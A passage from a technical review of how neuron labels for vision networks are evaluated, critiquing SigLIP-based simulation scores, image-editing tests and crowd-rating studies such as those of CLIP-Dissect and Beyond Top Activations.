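| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

A software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on the last two networks. All the correlations are far lower than those in *Linear Explanations*, where CLIP-Dissect alone reached 0.187 on ResNet-50, so only comparisons within the table are safe.

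The search raised the AUC on all six networks, but raised the correlation on only three and lowered it on the other three. Where the correlation fell, LINE had found labels whose pictures activate the neuron more strongly but which fit its behaviour on ordinary photographs slightly less well. The search helped most on the Places365 networks, probably because ImageNet's object names are a poor starting point for networks that recognise scenes.

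Describe-and-Dissect had the highest correlation on both Places365 networks, although LINE clearly beat it on CoSy. With 100 neurons per network, its lead is about 1.6 standard errors for ResNet-18 and 2.7 for ResNet-50, so the ResNet-50 result is fairly solid. One explanation is that its labels are broader, such as "various perched creatures", and cover more of a neuron's weaker activations. Another is that it uses BLIP and CLIP to generate labels, and a SigLIP judge may share some of their errors.

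Another experiment supports the first explanation. When Zaigrajew and colleagues joined LINE's three best labels with "and", the average correlation rose from 0.047 to 0.072, and LINE overtook Describe-and-Dissect on both Places365 networks. The average AUC barely changed, from 0.95 to 0.96. Single labels evidently left out part of what the neurons respond to, and the CoSy score barely reflected this omission.

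### Removing an object from a photograph

Generated pictures show whether a concept is enough to activate a neuron, and edited photographs can show whether the concept is necessary. Researchers can remove the labelled object from a photograph and leave the rest of the scene alone. If the label is correct, the activation should fall. The object's usual surroundings stay in the picture, so their absence can't explain the fall.

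For a neuron whose top images show cats in cartons, two edits of the same photograph can distinguish between three labels:

| Edit | If "carton" is right | If "cat" is right | If "cat in a carton" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cat | Stays high | Falls | Falls |
| Remove the carton | Falls | Stays high | Falls |

The third label matters because Contrastive Semantic Projection can label a neuron as responding to cartons in general when it responds only to cats in cartons. The two edits would reveal this error.

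Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE's labels for neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. They took photographs that strongly activated a neuron and used the editing model Qwen-Image-Edit to remove the labelled object. Removing a volcano brought one neuron's activation close to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. These are good examples, but the study doesn't report an average drop over a random sample of neurons, so the examples don't show how often LINE's labels pass the test.

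The editing model also made mistakes. Sometimes it left the object in place or changed something unrelated. If the activation stays high after such an edit, the label may still be right. Errors in the other direction are more dangerous, because they make a wrong label look correct. Some edited images had a different resolution from the originals, and when the researchers edited more photographs, they noticed that this could lower activations by itself. A useful control would be to have the same model remove an unrelated object of similar size:

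effect of the label = activation after the unrelated edit − activation after removing the labelled object

Any loss that editing causes in general would then largely cancel out.

Someone also has to check that each edit worked, which Zaigrajew and colleagues say requires manual inspection. Using an image-text model for this would bring back the original problem, since a judge that overlooks cartons under cats would also overlook a carton the editor failed to remove. People can do this reliably because they only need to compare two pictures, without knowing anything about the neuron.

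Even removing an object perfectly can't distinguish between some labels. Removing a steam train from a photograph also removes a train, a vehicle and probably some smoke, so a drop in activation supports all four labels equally. To separate them, the editor would have to replace the steam train with an electric one, or remove the smoke and keep the train. Labels such as "blue" or "stripes" don't name an object that can be removed, so the editor has to recolour or repaint a surface while keeping its shape.

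## Human ratings of the top-activating images

Researchers often ask people to check labels because people don't share CLIP's training. Usually, a person sees the images that activate a neuron most strongly and says whether the label fits them.

### The two studies of CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng first had two evaluators judge CLIP-Dissect's labels for 500 random neurons, 50 from each of five layers in two networks. For each neuron, the evaluators saw the ten top-activating images and answered whether the label matched them. "Yes" (1 point) meant that the label fitted most of the images. "Maybe" (0.5) meant that it fitted about half of them, or that it fitted most but was slightly inaccurate or too generic. "No" counted as 0. The average score was 0.655.

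The paper takes this to mean that the labels matched 65.5% of the neurons well, but the same average could come from 31% clear matches and 69% partial ones. Partial matches were common. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of neurons and opposite answers for 2.4%, so exactly one of them must have said "maybe" for the other 29.2%.

For a more objective measure, Oikarinen and Weng paid online workers to rate up to 200 neurons in each of the same layers. Three workers rated each label from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), again using ten images. The average was 3.57, between neutral and agreement. As a check, workers also rated words drawn at random from the list of 20,000, for ten neurons per layer. These averaged 2.61, although very few random words fit a given set of ten images, so careful raters should have given mostly ones and twos.

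Careless clicking can't fully explain this. Suppose some workers clicked at random, averaging 3, while the rest gave every random word a 1. About 80% of the ratings would have to be random clicks for the random words to average 2.61. The careful 20% would then have to rate the real labels 5.9 on average to bring the overall mean to 3.57, but the scale ends at 5. So some workers who looked at the pictures must have rated random words leniently, perhaps because they accepted a loose connection.

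CLIP-Dissect's rating of 3.57 is less impressive when compared with the baseline of 2.61. It is 64% of the way from the lowest possible rating, 1, to the highest, 5, but only 40% of the way from the baseline to 5. The 40% is a rough figure because the baseline comes from few neurons, but a rating just above 3 is clearly weak evidence for a label.

Leniency probably also depends on how the question is asked. In *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), workers saw ten images and ten concepts, five from a vision-language model and five chosen at random, and ticked every relevant concept. They ticked only 7.4% of the random ones. A bad label may be easier to reject when better ones are shown with it, although the two studies also used different images and workers.

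### Four labels side by side

Bai and colleagues used this kind of comparison to test Describe-and-Dissect, which summarises captions of a neuron's top images. Three workers per neuron saw ten top-activating images and one label from each of four methods. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each label accurately described most of the images, then picked the best label. The study covered 800 neurons in ResNet-50 and 200 in a ResNet-18 trained on scene photographs.

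| Method | Mean rating, ResNet-50 | Mean rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen as best, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 4.14 | 50.9% | 54.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 3.52 | 23.1% | 19.4% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 3.14 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 3.33 | 12.7% | 12.6% |

The study did not include random labels. If random labels had scored about 2.6 here too, MILAN's labels would have scored only about half a point higher.

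Bai and colleagues checked whether workers were consistent. They discarded a response if the label chosen as best was not among those the same worker had rated highest, and 27% of responses failed this test. The test is weak, since someone who clicks at random passes it 36% of the time, and someone who gives all four labels the same rating always passes. If every failure came from random clicking, about a fifth of the responses that passed were also random.

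Random clicks bring the four averages closer together, so they can't explain Describe-and-Dissect's lead. The choice of images may explain part of it, because the workers saw the images that Describe-and-Dissect had selected by highest average activation. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that selecting by peak activation would probably have suited MILAN better, and that no choice is good for every method. The test also used no new images, so a method that summarises the top images well has an advantage even if its label doesn't describe anything else the neuron does.

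Two smaller experiments tested how Describe-and-Dissect chooses among its candidate labels. Testing the candidates on generated pictures raised the average rating only from 3.84 to 3.97. When volunteers compared ways of ranking the candidates, the version that uses CLIP to compare images scored 3.93, and the same version without CLIP scored 3.91. Using CLIP in this step therefore made no visible difference to people, at least when they judged by the top-activating images.

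### Descriptions that people write themselves

Hernandez and colleagues evaluated MILAN by comparing its labels with descriptions they collected from three workers per neuron. On four networks that MILAN had not been trained on, its labels had a text similarity (BERTScore) of 0.31 to 0.38 with these descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. On the same networks, the workers' descriptions had a similarity of only 0.17 to 0.27 with one another.

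MILAN therefore seems to agree with people better than they agree with one another, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If its score counts only the closest of the three human descriptions, that alone will raise it. A typical phrase can also be closer to each of three unusual descriptions than those descriptions are to one another.

Some of the disagreement is only about wording. For one neuron, the workers wrote "objects that are in pairs", "two of the same object next to each other" and "the edge of two round things next to each other". For another, they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes", which are different claims about the neuron. Both kinds of disagreement lower the agreement measured by text similarity.

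Bai and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by keeping only the 103 neurons for which at least two of the three descriptions were similar. Even then, the average similarity between descriptions was 0.12 under the text encoder mpnet, while using the label "depictions" for every neuron scored 0.25. The ranking of the methods also depended on the encoder. Describe-and-Dissect came first under CLIP's text encoder and last under mpnet, and CLIP-Dissect did the opposite.

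### Why top images measure only recall

In all of these studies, people saw only images that activate the neuron strongly. They could check whether those images contain the concept, but not whether other images that contain it also activate the neuron. The first question concerns recall and the second precision. Suppose a probing set has 1,000 images, and a neuron fires on the 50 that show dogs:

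| Label | Images that fit the label | Activating images that fit the label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Dog | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 200 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Photograph | 1,000 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

A rater who sees ten of the 50 dog pictures can reject "beagle", because most of the ten show other breeds, but "dog", "animal" and "photograph" fit them all. The evidence against "animal" is the 150 pictures of other animals that leave the neuron inactive, which the rater never sees. Correlation over the ten pictures can't help either, because the neuron fires in all of them. If its activation *a* hardly varies, cov(a, c) is close to zero for every label.

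Raters can still guess that a label is too broad. If all ten pictures show dogs, they have reason to doubt the label "animal", and CLIP-Dissect's two evaluators had a rule for labels that were too generic. But the pictures often give raters no evidence that a label is too broad, as with the pet neuron in the six-picture example.

Raters in this kind of study are therefore fairly unlikely to mark down vague labels. Bai and colleagues report that Describe-and-Dissect gives labels such as "patterned items" when a neuron has no clear meaning. On ResNet-50, raters clearly preferred its labels to CLIP-Dissect's, but CLIP-Dissect scored higher on simulation correlation, which also counts images that don't activate the neuron. Labels that are too broad would produce this reversal, but so would a SigLIP judge that handles longer phrases badly.

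Even recall in these studies covers only the strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng took neurons that CLIP-Dissect had labelled with high confidence and looked at images sampled from further down the activation ranking. The labels fitted the top 0.1% of images quite well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the label. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable because the ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, or 0.1% of the total, so even a perfect sea lion detector must have other things in its top 1%. Labels for colours held up better, probably because many more images contain any given colour.

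### FALCON's comparison images

The study of FALCON is a partial exception, because its raters also saw images that hardly activate the neuron. For each of 93 neurons, Kalibhat and colleagues showed workers crops of strongly activating images (group A) and the similar images with low activation that FALCON uses for comparison (group B). Three workers judged which of FALCON's six best words fitted group A but not group B. By majority, they accepted 84% of all words and 95% of the top-ranked ones. Their selections overlapped by 79% on average.

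With this design, a rater can reject "dog" for the neuron that responds to komondors, because group B shows other dogs. But FALCON had already discarded words it found in group B's captions, so these images were unlikely to help raters catch many wrong labels it had missed. An independent set of inactive images would have been a harder test.

The paper also leaves unclear which words the workers ticked, since it describes the task once as choosing the words that fit and once as choosing those that don't. In the second version, a worker who ticks nothing accepts all six words. Kalibhat and colleagues planned no control questions, but they used a few poorly labelled neurons to check whether workers were reliable.

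The paper also reports a figure called recall, which counts words instead of images. It is the share of the accepted words that appear among FALCON's first k words, so it reaches 100% when k is six. The figure doesn't change if the neuron also responds to something that none of the six words describes.

In a second study, workers compared labels from three methods for 115 neurons and chose the words that best described group A but not group B. They picked FALCON's in 86.4% of cases, MILAN's in 13.5% and Network Dissection's in 0.1%. Only FALCON had used group B to choose its words. Its labels may well be better, but this advantage probably widened the margin.

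### How a person can approve a judge's error

A rater can easily reject a label that names something the pictures don't show. People and CLIP tend to agree on these clear cases. In Kalibhat and colleagues' study, the words that every worker accepted had an average CLIP score of 0.284, while those that every worker rejected averaged 0.067. It is harder to catch a label that names something that is in the pictures but isn't what activates the neuron.

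Suppose that all ten top images of the carton neuron show cartons, and eight of them also show cats on top of the cartons. CLIP fails to detect the cartons and outputs the label "cat". A worker asked whether "cat" describes most of the images will correctly say yes. But nobody asks the worker about "carton", the label CLIP missed, so the worker's approval does not independently confirm that "cat" is the right label for the neuron.

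Showing raters both labels would help, since a careful rater would count ten cartons and eight cats. But some method has to propose "carton" first. If raters judge only whether a label fits most of the images, both labels pass.

The word "most" can also lead raters to ignore the best evidence. For the spider-web feature that Bouanani and colleagues studied, one of the ten top images shows an empty web. That is a strong reason to doubt the label "spider", but a single exception doesn't change whether the label fits most of the images.

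High ratings in early layers need particular caution for this reason. In both studies of CLIP-Dissect, raters scored the first layer's labels highest, with crowd averages of 3.83 and 3.90 in the two networks. Many of these labels may be right, because colours are easy to name and recognise. But CLIP-Dissect and human annotators both gave the label "underwater" to a neuron that probably detects blue, so raters who see its top images would probably approve that label.

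Raters can also reject a correct label, such as "heron" for the neurons whose top images showed dolphins and dinosaurs.

### Studies without labels

Other studies leave out the text and test whether people can work out what a neuron responds to. The largest, by Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) describes the task, in which participants see the images that activate a unit most and least, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. They chose correctly 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, compared with 50% for guessing. More capable models were not necessarily easier to understand.

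These results are good evidence that many units are at least partly coherent to people. A participant who does well has found a pattern that carries over to new images, and the result doesn't depend on a labeller, judge or vocabulary. Poor labels for these units therefore can't be explained simply by the units being incoherent.

Some of the accuracy comes from elimination, however. Colin and colleagues repeated the task but replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because they could rule out an image that resembled the least activating ones. The most activating images raised accuracy above these baselines by 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, so ViT-B/32 had the larger gain even though ResNet-50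 had the higher raw accuracy.

Colin and colleagues therefore removed the choice between two images. In their task, participants study a feature's top images, with heatmaps that show where it fires, and then click where they expect it to fire in a new image. Let p be the share of the new image's heatmap with values no higher than at the click, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

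score = 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click on a spot with average activation scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance, and a click on the peak scores 1. If 80% of the heatmap lies below its average, a click at the 95th percentile scores 0.875. On sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers, median scores ranged from 0.71 for DINOv2 and SigLIP to 0.86 for an ordinary classifier, with CLIP at 0.80. So people can often predict where a feature fires without seeing a label for it.

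Participants can make such predictions correctly even when they are wrong about what the neuron responds to. Whether they think the carton neuron responds to cats or to cartons, they will choose a new picture of a cat in a carton over a picture of a beach, and will click near the right place. Participants who think a dog neuron responds to animals in general will still choose a dog over a car, so the two-image task can miss an overly broad idea, as ratings do.

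Some coherent neurons may have no good short label. In *FaCT* (2025), raters scored from 1 to 5 whether a set of images showed a single concept, and their instructions included an example that is easy to see but hard to put into a word. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) also distinguishes whether people can learn a concept from whether a text can describe it. A low rating for a label can therefore mean that the label is wrong, the neuron is incoherent, or the concept is hard to name.

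*CFM* (2026) helps distinguish these cases by having workers rate the consistency of a feature's images and the quality of its name in separate tasks. The consistency task covered 908 features and 92 control sets of images drawn at random from all features, as a baseline for rater leniency. But consistency ratings have a bias against general concepts, which, according to *CFM*, can seem less consistent because their images are more varied. A neuron that responds to all animals may therefore get a lower rating than one that responds to pugs.

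Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe features in their own words, but still used an image-text model, CLIP, to score how well each description matched crops of the top images. A correct description of a background or a texture could get a low score if CLIP misses that property. Six other vision-language encoders gave similar results, but they may miss the same properties. The participants' confidence was also an unreliable guide, as it was highest for DINOv2, whose features came last both in the clicking task and in how well people's descriptions agreed.

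The two-image task could test labels directly if some participants saw only the label and others saw only the example images. If the participants who saw the label did worse, the label would have left out something that people can see in the images. To distinguish "cat" from "carton", the new images would have to include a cat without a carton and a carton without a cat.

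## Human ratings across all images

People can tell whether a label is too broad only if they also see images that don't activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the first crowd study of neuron labels to include such images. They published it in 2025 and revised it for CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, under the title *Beyond Top Activations*. The two versions differ in design and in some of their results.

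In each task, a worker sees 15 photographs and a label, such as "ground beetle", and selects the photographs that contain it. The worker learns nothing about the neuron. The researchers combine the answers into a concept vector *c* and correlate it with the activation vector *a*, using the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set.

If the carton neuron has the label "cat", workers in this study also mark cats on sofas and in gardens. Those photographs don't activate the neuron, so the correlation falls.

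The obstacle to having people rate every photograph is the cost, about $600 per label with three workers per photograph. The workers' mistakes also distort the result. Suppose a label names a concept that appears in 50 of 50,000 photographs, and the neuron fires on exactly those 50. A worker who checks all 50,000 with an error rate of 13% will mark about 44 photographs that contain the concept and about 6,500 that don't. The correlation between the worker's marks and the neuron's activations will be 0.07, even though the label is perfect.

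### Choosing the photographs

If workers rated only a small random sample, they would often see no examples of the concept, because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 photographs contain the concept, a random sample of 180 will include none of them about five times out of six.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which draws informative photographs more often and then corrects for having done so. The correlation is an average over all n photographs,

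ρ = (1/n) Σ āᵢ · c̄ᵢ

where the bars mean that each vector has been shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If S is the set of draws and q(xᵢ) the probability of drawing photograph xᵢ, the estimate is

estimate = (1/|S|) Σ āᵢ · c̄ᵢ · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

with the sum running over the draws. Here p is 1/n, the probability under uniform sampling. A photograph that is ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much.

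The best choice of q is proportional to |āᵢ · c̄ᵢ|, the size of a photograph's contribution. If all the contributions were positive, every draw would then add the same amount to the estimate, and it wouldn't matter which photographs came up. But *c* is what the workers are supposed to supply, so nobody knows these contributions in advance. The researchers use SigLIP's estimates of *c* in their place. The CVPR version mixes the result with uniform sampling:

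q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 · p(x)

According to *Beyond Top Activations*, SigLIP's guidance reduces the number of photographs needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13.

SigLIP has now influenced which photographs people see. In principle this does not bias the result, because the weights p/q undo any preference in the sampling. Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, explain the general conditions. The sampling must give some probability to everything that could contribute to the average. If it gives too little to something important, the weights vary wildly and the estimate becomes unstable. Mixing in a fixed distribution, known as a defensive mixture, limits the damage. Here q is never below 0.2 · p, so no photograph can count more than five times as much as it would under uniform sampling.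 (Strictly, only the average is unbiased. The correlation also depends on the mean and standard deviation of *c*, which have to be estimated too.)

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of a study, but researchers run the study once, and a single study can still repeat SigLIP's mistakes. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 photographs, all of cartons, and SigLIP detects only 50 of those cartons because cats are sitting in the others. The formula for q makes each missed carton about as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling. A sample of 180 will contain 0.18 of them on average, so in about five studies out of six the workers will see none. Even if the workers make no mistakes, "carton" will then score about 0.71 instead of 1, the same score SigLIP would have given it without them. In the remaining studies, a single missed carton will count as 278 photographs, making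 the estimate far too high and offsetting the low estimates on average.

An experiment in the CVPR version fits this example. Oikarinen and colleagues grouped 2,048 neurons by how well SigLIP detects their concepts, then measured the average relative error of the correlation estimated from 180 photographs with no rater noise. The first column gives SigLIP's AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

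| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Error, uniform sampling | Error, guided by SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27.1% | 26.8% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 40.8% | 35.1% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 44.7% | 29.9% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51.3% | 21.0% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 67.7% | 8.9% |

SigLIP's guidance helps greatly with concepts it detects well and hardly at all with those it can't detect. It does no harm in the second case, but the claimed saving in human ratings disappears for the labels that most need a human check. The researchers add that concepts that are both rare and hard for SigLIP need a larger sample.

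Using CLIP instead of SigLIP as the guiding model raised the error by about 5% in relative terms, and using SigLIP 2 lowered it by about 2%. The method therefore tolerates a somewhat weaker model, but these results can't rule out blind spots that all three models share.

A better safeguard is to leave the image-text model out. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried sampling by activation alone, with q proportional to the square of āᵢ and again mixed with one-fifth uniform sampling. This was less efficient than using SigLIP but far better than uniform sampling. It would work very well in the carton example because the neuron fires equally on all 100 cartons, so about 72 of the 180 draws would be cartons that SigLIP missed. It is weaker at finding photographs that contain the concept but don't activate the neuron, which show that a label is too broad.

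### Combining the workers' answers

The workers received $0.05 for a task that takes about 15 seconds, or one second per photograph. The 2025 version puts their error rate at 13%, and the CVPR version at about 23%. Several workers therefore rate each photograph, and the researchers combine their answers with Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. If k of m workers select a photograph and each worker errs with probability η, the probability that the concept is present is

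P = π · (1 − η)ᵏ · ηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π · (1 − η)ᵏ · ηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π) · ηᵏ · (1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

The prior π is the probability assigned before anyone has answered. The researchers report results with two kinds of prior. The uniform prior is the same low number for every photograph, 0.01 in the 2025 version and 0.05 in the CVPR version. The SigLIP prior is SigLIP's estimate for each photograph.

The table applies the formula to three workers with an error rate of 23%. The two SigLIP estimates are invented.

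| Workers who select the photograph | Uniform prior (0.05) | SigLIP estimate of 0.001 | SigLIP estimate of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.001 | Almost 0 | 0.19 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.02 | Almost 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.97 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.66 | 0.04 | Almost 1 |

With the uniform prior, two yes votes out of three carry little weight, because false alarms are common and most concepts are rare. A majority vote would count them as a full yes. The SigLIP prior can outweigh the workers' votes. If SigLIP misses a carton under a cat and assigns it a probability of 0.001, yes votes from all three workers raise that only to 0.04. If SigLIP assigns a probability of 0.9 to a beak based on the rest of the bird, the probability is still 0.73 after two of the three workers say there is no beak.

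The SigLIP prior reduces error where SigLIP is usually right. Oikarinen and colleagues tested both priors on ten ResNet-50 neurons. They collected nine ratings for each of 600 photographs per neuron and treated ImageNet's labels as correct. For the amount of data in the CVPR study, they expect an error of around 20% with the SigLIP prior and 25% with the uniform one. The SigLIP prior is probably the better choice for scoring a common object accurately, but it should not be used to test whether SigLIP is a good judge, because the "human" scores then partly depend on SigLIP's own outputs.

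The connection is closer for Linear Explanations. The CVPR version takes its prior from the SigLIP model ViT-L-16-384, which Oikarinen and Weng originally used to choose the labels. If the crowd study reused those labels, as one identical score suggests, the same model chose the labels and supplied the prior.

### Two versions of one study

Both versions cover 100 random neurons in each of two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Five methods label each neuron, giving 1,000 neuron-label pairs.

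| | 2025 version | CVPR version |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs per pair | 90 | 180 |
| Workers per photograph | 2 | 3 |
| Estimated worker error | 13% | 23% |
| Expected error of a score, uniform prior | 16% | 25% |
| Expected error of a score, SigLIP prior | 12% | 20% |
| Cost of the study | $720 | $2,160 |
| Estimated cost by conventional methods | $108,000 | $90,000 |
| Claimed saving | 150-fold | 40-fold |

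A 2025 workshop poster reports a saving of about 60-fold, from $45,000 to $800. The researchers actually spent the $800, but the $45,000 is an estimate of what uniform sampling and majority voting would cost for equal accuracy. Even the lowest estimate gives a large saving, which makes this kind of study newly affordable for an ordinary research group.

The expected error went up in the CVPR version even though each pair received 540 ratings instead of 180. The 2025 version evidently overestimated how reliable its workers were, so the small differences it found between methods are less trustworthy than they seemed.

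Agreement among the workers supports the same conclusion. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. In the main CVPR study it was 0.27 for labels of ResNet-50 neurons and 0.19 for ViT-B/16. On the ten test neurons, crowd workers reached 0.40, while three of the researchers, rating fewer photographs, reached 0.77. Careful raters can therefore agree much more closely than the crowd workers did, at least about ImageNet classes. Some labels are also impossible to rate, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which MAIA sometimes returned.

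### How people and SigLIP rank the methods

The researchers also used SigLIP's simulation correlations to choose which five of the eight candidate methods people would evaluate. Network Dissection and MILAN were among those excluded. If SigLIP had scored MILAN's phrases wrongly, this study could not have revealed the error. The exclusion could equally have hidden some agreement between SigLIP and human raters, since raters in other studies also ranked these two methods low.

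The next two tables show the average correlations for ResNet-50 and then ViT-B/16. "SigLIP alone" is the automated score, and the other columns use people's ratings with the prior named in the column heading. Standard errors for the human scores are 0.005 to 0.013 for ResNet-50 and 0.012 to 0.022 for ViT-B/16.

| ResNet-50 | SigLIP alone | 2025, uniform prior | 2025, SigLIP prior | CVPR, uniform prior | CVPR, SigLIP prior |
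|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, fitted with SigLIP | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.126 | 0.180 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.136 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.098 | 0.147 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.101 | 0.118 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.088 | 0.099 |

| ViT-B/16 | SigLIP alone | 2025, uniform prior | 2025, SigLIP prior | CVPR, uniform prior | CVPR, SigLIP prior |
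|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, fitted with SigLIP | 0.297 | 0.151 | 0.238 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.185 | 0.123 | 0.186 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| MAIA | 0.150 | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.056 | 0.126 |
| INVERT | 0.134 | 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.090 |

In the 2025 version, human ratings with the uniform prior ranked the five methods for ViT-B/16 exactly as SigLIP did. Two unrelated rankings of five methods would match only once in 120 times, but this match is weaker confirmation than those odds suggest because the last three methods were close in both versions. Their order reversed in the CVPR version, where Describe-and-Dissect came third and MAIA last, less than one standard error apart. The data can't establish any order among these three methods.

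On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect ranks fourth under SigLIP, second in the 2025 version with the uniform prior, and third with the SigLIP prior. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect when it ranks second is 0.008, or 0.4 standard errors, so that rank could easily be luck. Its lead over INVERT in the 2025 version is about two standard errors, a possible sign that SigLIP undervalues labels written by a language model, but that lead shrinks to about a quarter of a standard error in the CVPR version.

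The SigLIP prior consistently moves the human results for ViT-B/16 closer to SigLIP's. In the CVPR version, it changes the ranking to match SigLIP's exactly, and it raises the score of Linear Explanations by 141% but that of Describe-and-Dissect by only 31%. A good prior would also raise scores unevenly, because it removes more noise from some labels than from others, but the agreement between this column and SigLIP alone still isn't independent evidence. Oikarinen and colleagues found nearly the same results with SigLIP 2 as the prior, which is unsurprising because the two models are closely related.

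### The lead of Linear Explanations

The most important comparison for circularity is between Linear Explanations, which uses SigLIP to choose labels, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP. If SigLIP's scores are biased towards labels chosen with SigLIP, the gap between the two methods should be smaller in human ratings than in SigLIP's scores.

| Source of the scores | Lead on ResNet-50 | Lead on ViT-B/16 |
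|---|---|---|
| SigLIP alone | 27% | 61% |
| People, 2025 version, uniform prior | 19% | 23% |
| People, 2025 version, SigLIP prior | 16% | 28% |
| People, CVPR version, uniform prior | 24% | 9% |
| People, CVPR version, SigLIP prior | 33% | 56% |

On ResNet-50, the lead is roughly the same in human ratings as when measured with SigLIP. On ViT-B/16, it is 61% when measured with SigLIP, but human ratings put it at 23% in the 2025 version and 9% in the CVPR version. With the SigLIP prior, the CVPR figure rises to 56%.

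Favouritism would produce this pattern, but the uncertainty is large. In the 2025 version the gap on ViT-B/16 is 0.028, with a standard error of about 0.024 if the two averages are independent. In the CVPR version it is 0.008, with a standard error of about 0.018. Neither result shows that people prefer Linear Explanations on this network, but neither firmly excludes a lead of 61%, which is about 1.5 standard errors from the 2025 result and 1.9 from the CVPR result. The five methods probably labelled the same 100 neurons, so a paired comparison would be more precise.

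Worker noise lowers all the human scores, but this alone doesn't explain the smaller lead. If noise cut every score by the same proportion, the lead would stay at 61%. To shrink the lead, noise would have to lower the scores for Linear Explanations by a larger proportion than those for CLIP-Dissect. This is possible because CLIP-Dissect by default chooses from common English words, while the vocabulary of Linear Explanations includes ImageNet's class names, many of which are obscure species. The instructions told workers to look up words they didn't know, but few people will do that for a task that pays five cents. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that a crowd may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge.

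SigLIP's averages for these two methods also cover all 3,072 neurons in the ViT-B/16 layer, while the human averages cover a sample of 100. The standard errors already account for sampling variation, but scoring the same 100 neurons with SigLIP would remove the difference in coverage and take very little compute.

The CVPR version also includes a test that uses neither crowd workers nor SigLIP scores. For each class in three other datasets, the researchers found the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well its activation picked out images of that class. Neurons chosen using labels from Linear Explanations had the highest average AUC on all three datasets, with 0.787 on CIFAR-10, 0.746 on CIFAR-100 and 0.727 on Places365. CLIP-Dissect reached 0.763, 0.727 and 0.726. This supports ranking Linear Explanations first on ResNet-50, though its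 lead on Places365 was only 0.001. The researchers did not run this test on ViT-B/16, where the doubt is greatest.

### Whether SigLIP scoring is reliable

In the 2025 version, Oikarinen and colleagues conclude from the stable ranking of the methods that SigLIP-based evaluation is reliable. *Beyond Top Activations* is a little more cautious, calling SigLIP-based evaluation a reliable, cheap alternative to human evaluation, which it still considers the gold standard.

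Linear Explanations came first on both networks, in both versions and with both priors. In the CVPR version, human ratings with the uniform prior also agreed with SigLIP on second place for both networks. On the ten test neurons, the error of SigLIP alone was only about 15% higher, in relative terms, than that of the human study. SigLIP was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label with the uniform prior. The main study collected 540 per label, so its human-only score for any single label is probably noisier than SigLIP's, at least for the kind of label in that test.

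That kind of label suits SigLIP unusually well. All ten test concepts were ImageNet classes that the researchers had picked for being fairly unambiguous, and Oikarinen and Weng had calibrated SigLIP on ImageNet's labels. The test included no labels for textures, parts or combinations of objects, which image-text models handle badly. The main study covered only late layers, and the researchers warn that the ranking might differ for earlier ones.

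Averaging over 100 neurons also removes much of the workers' random error, but it would not reduce any bias in SigLIP's scores towards labels that a SigLIP model chose. So SigLIP can be more accurate than the crowd on a typical label and still exaggerate one method's lead.

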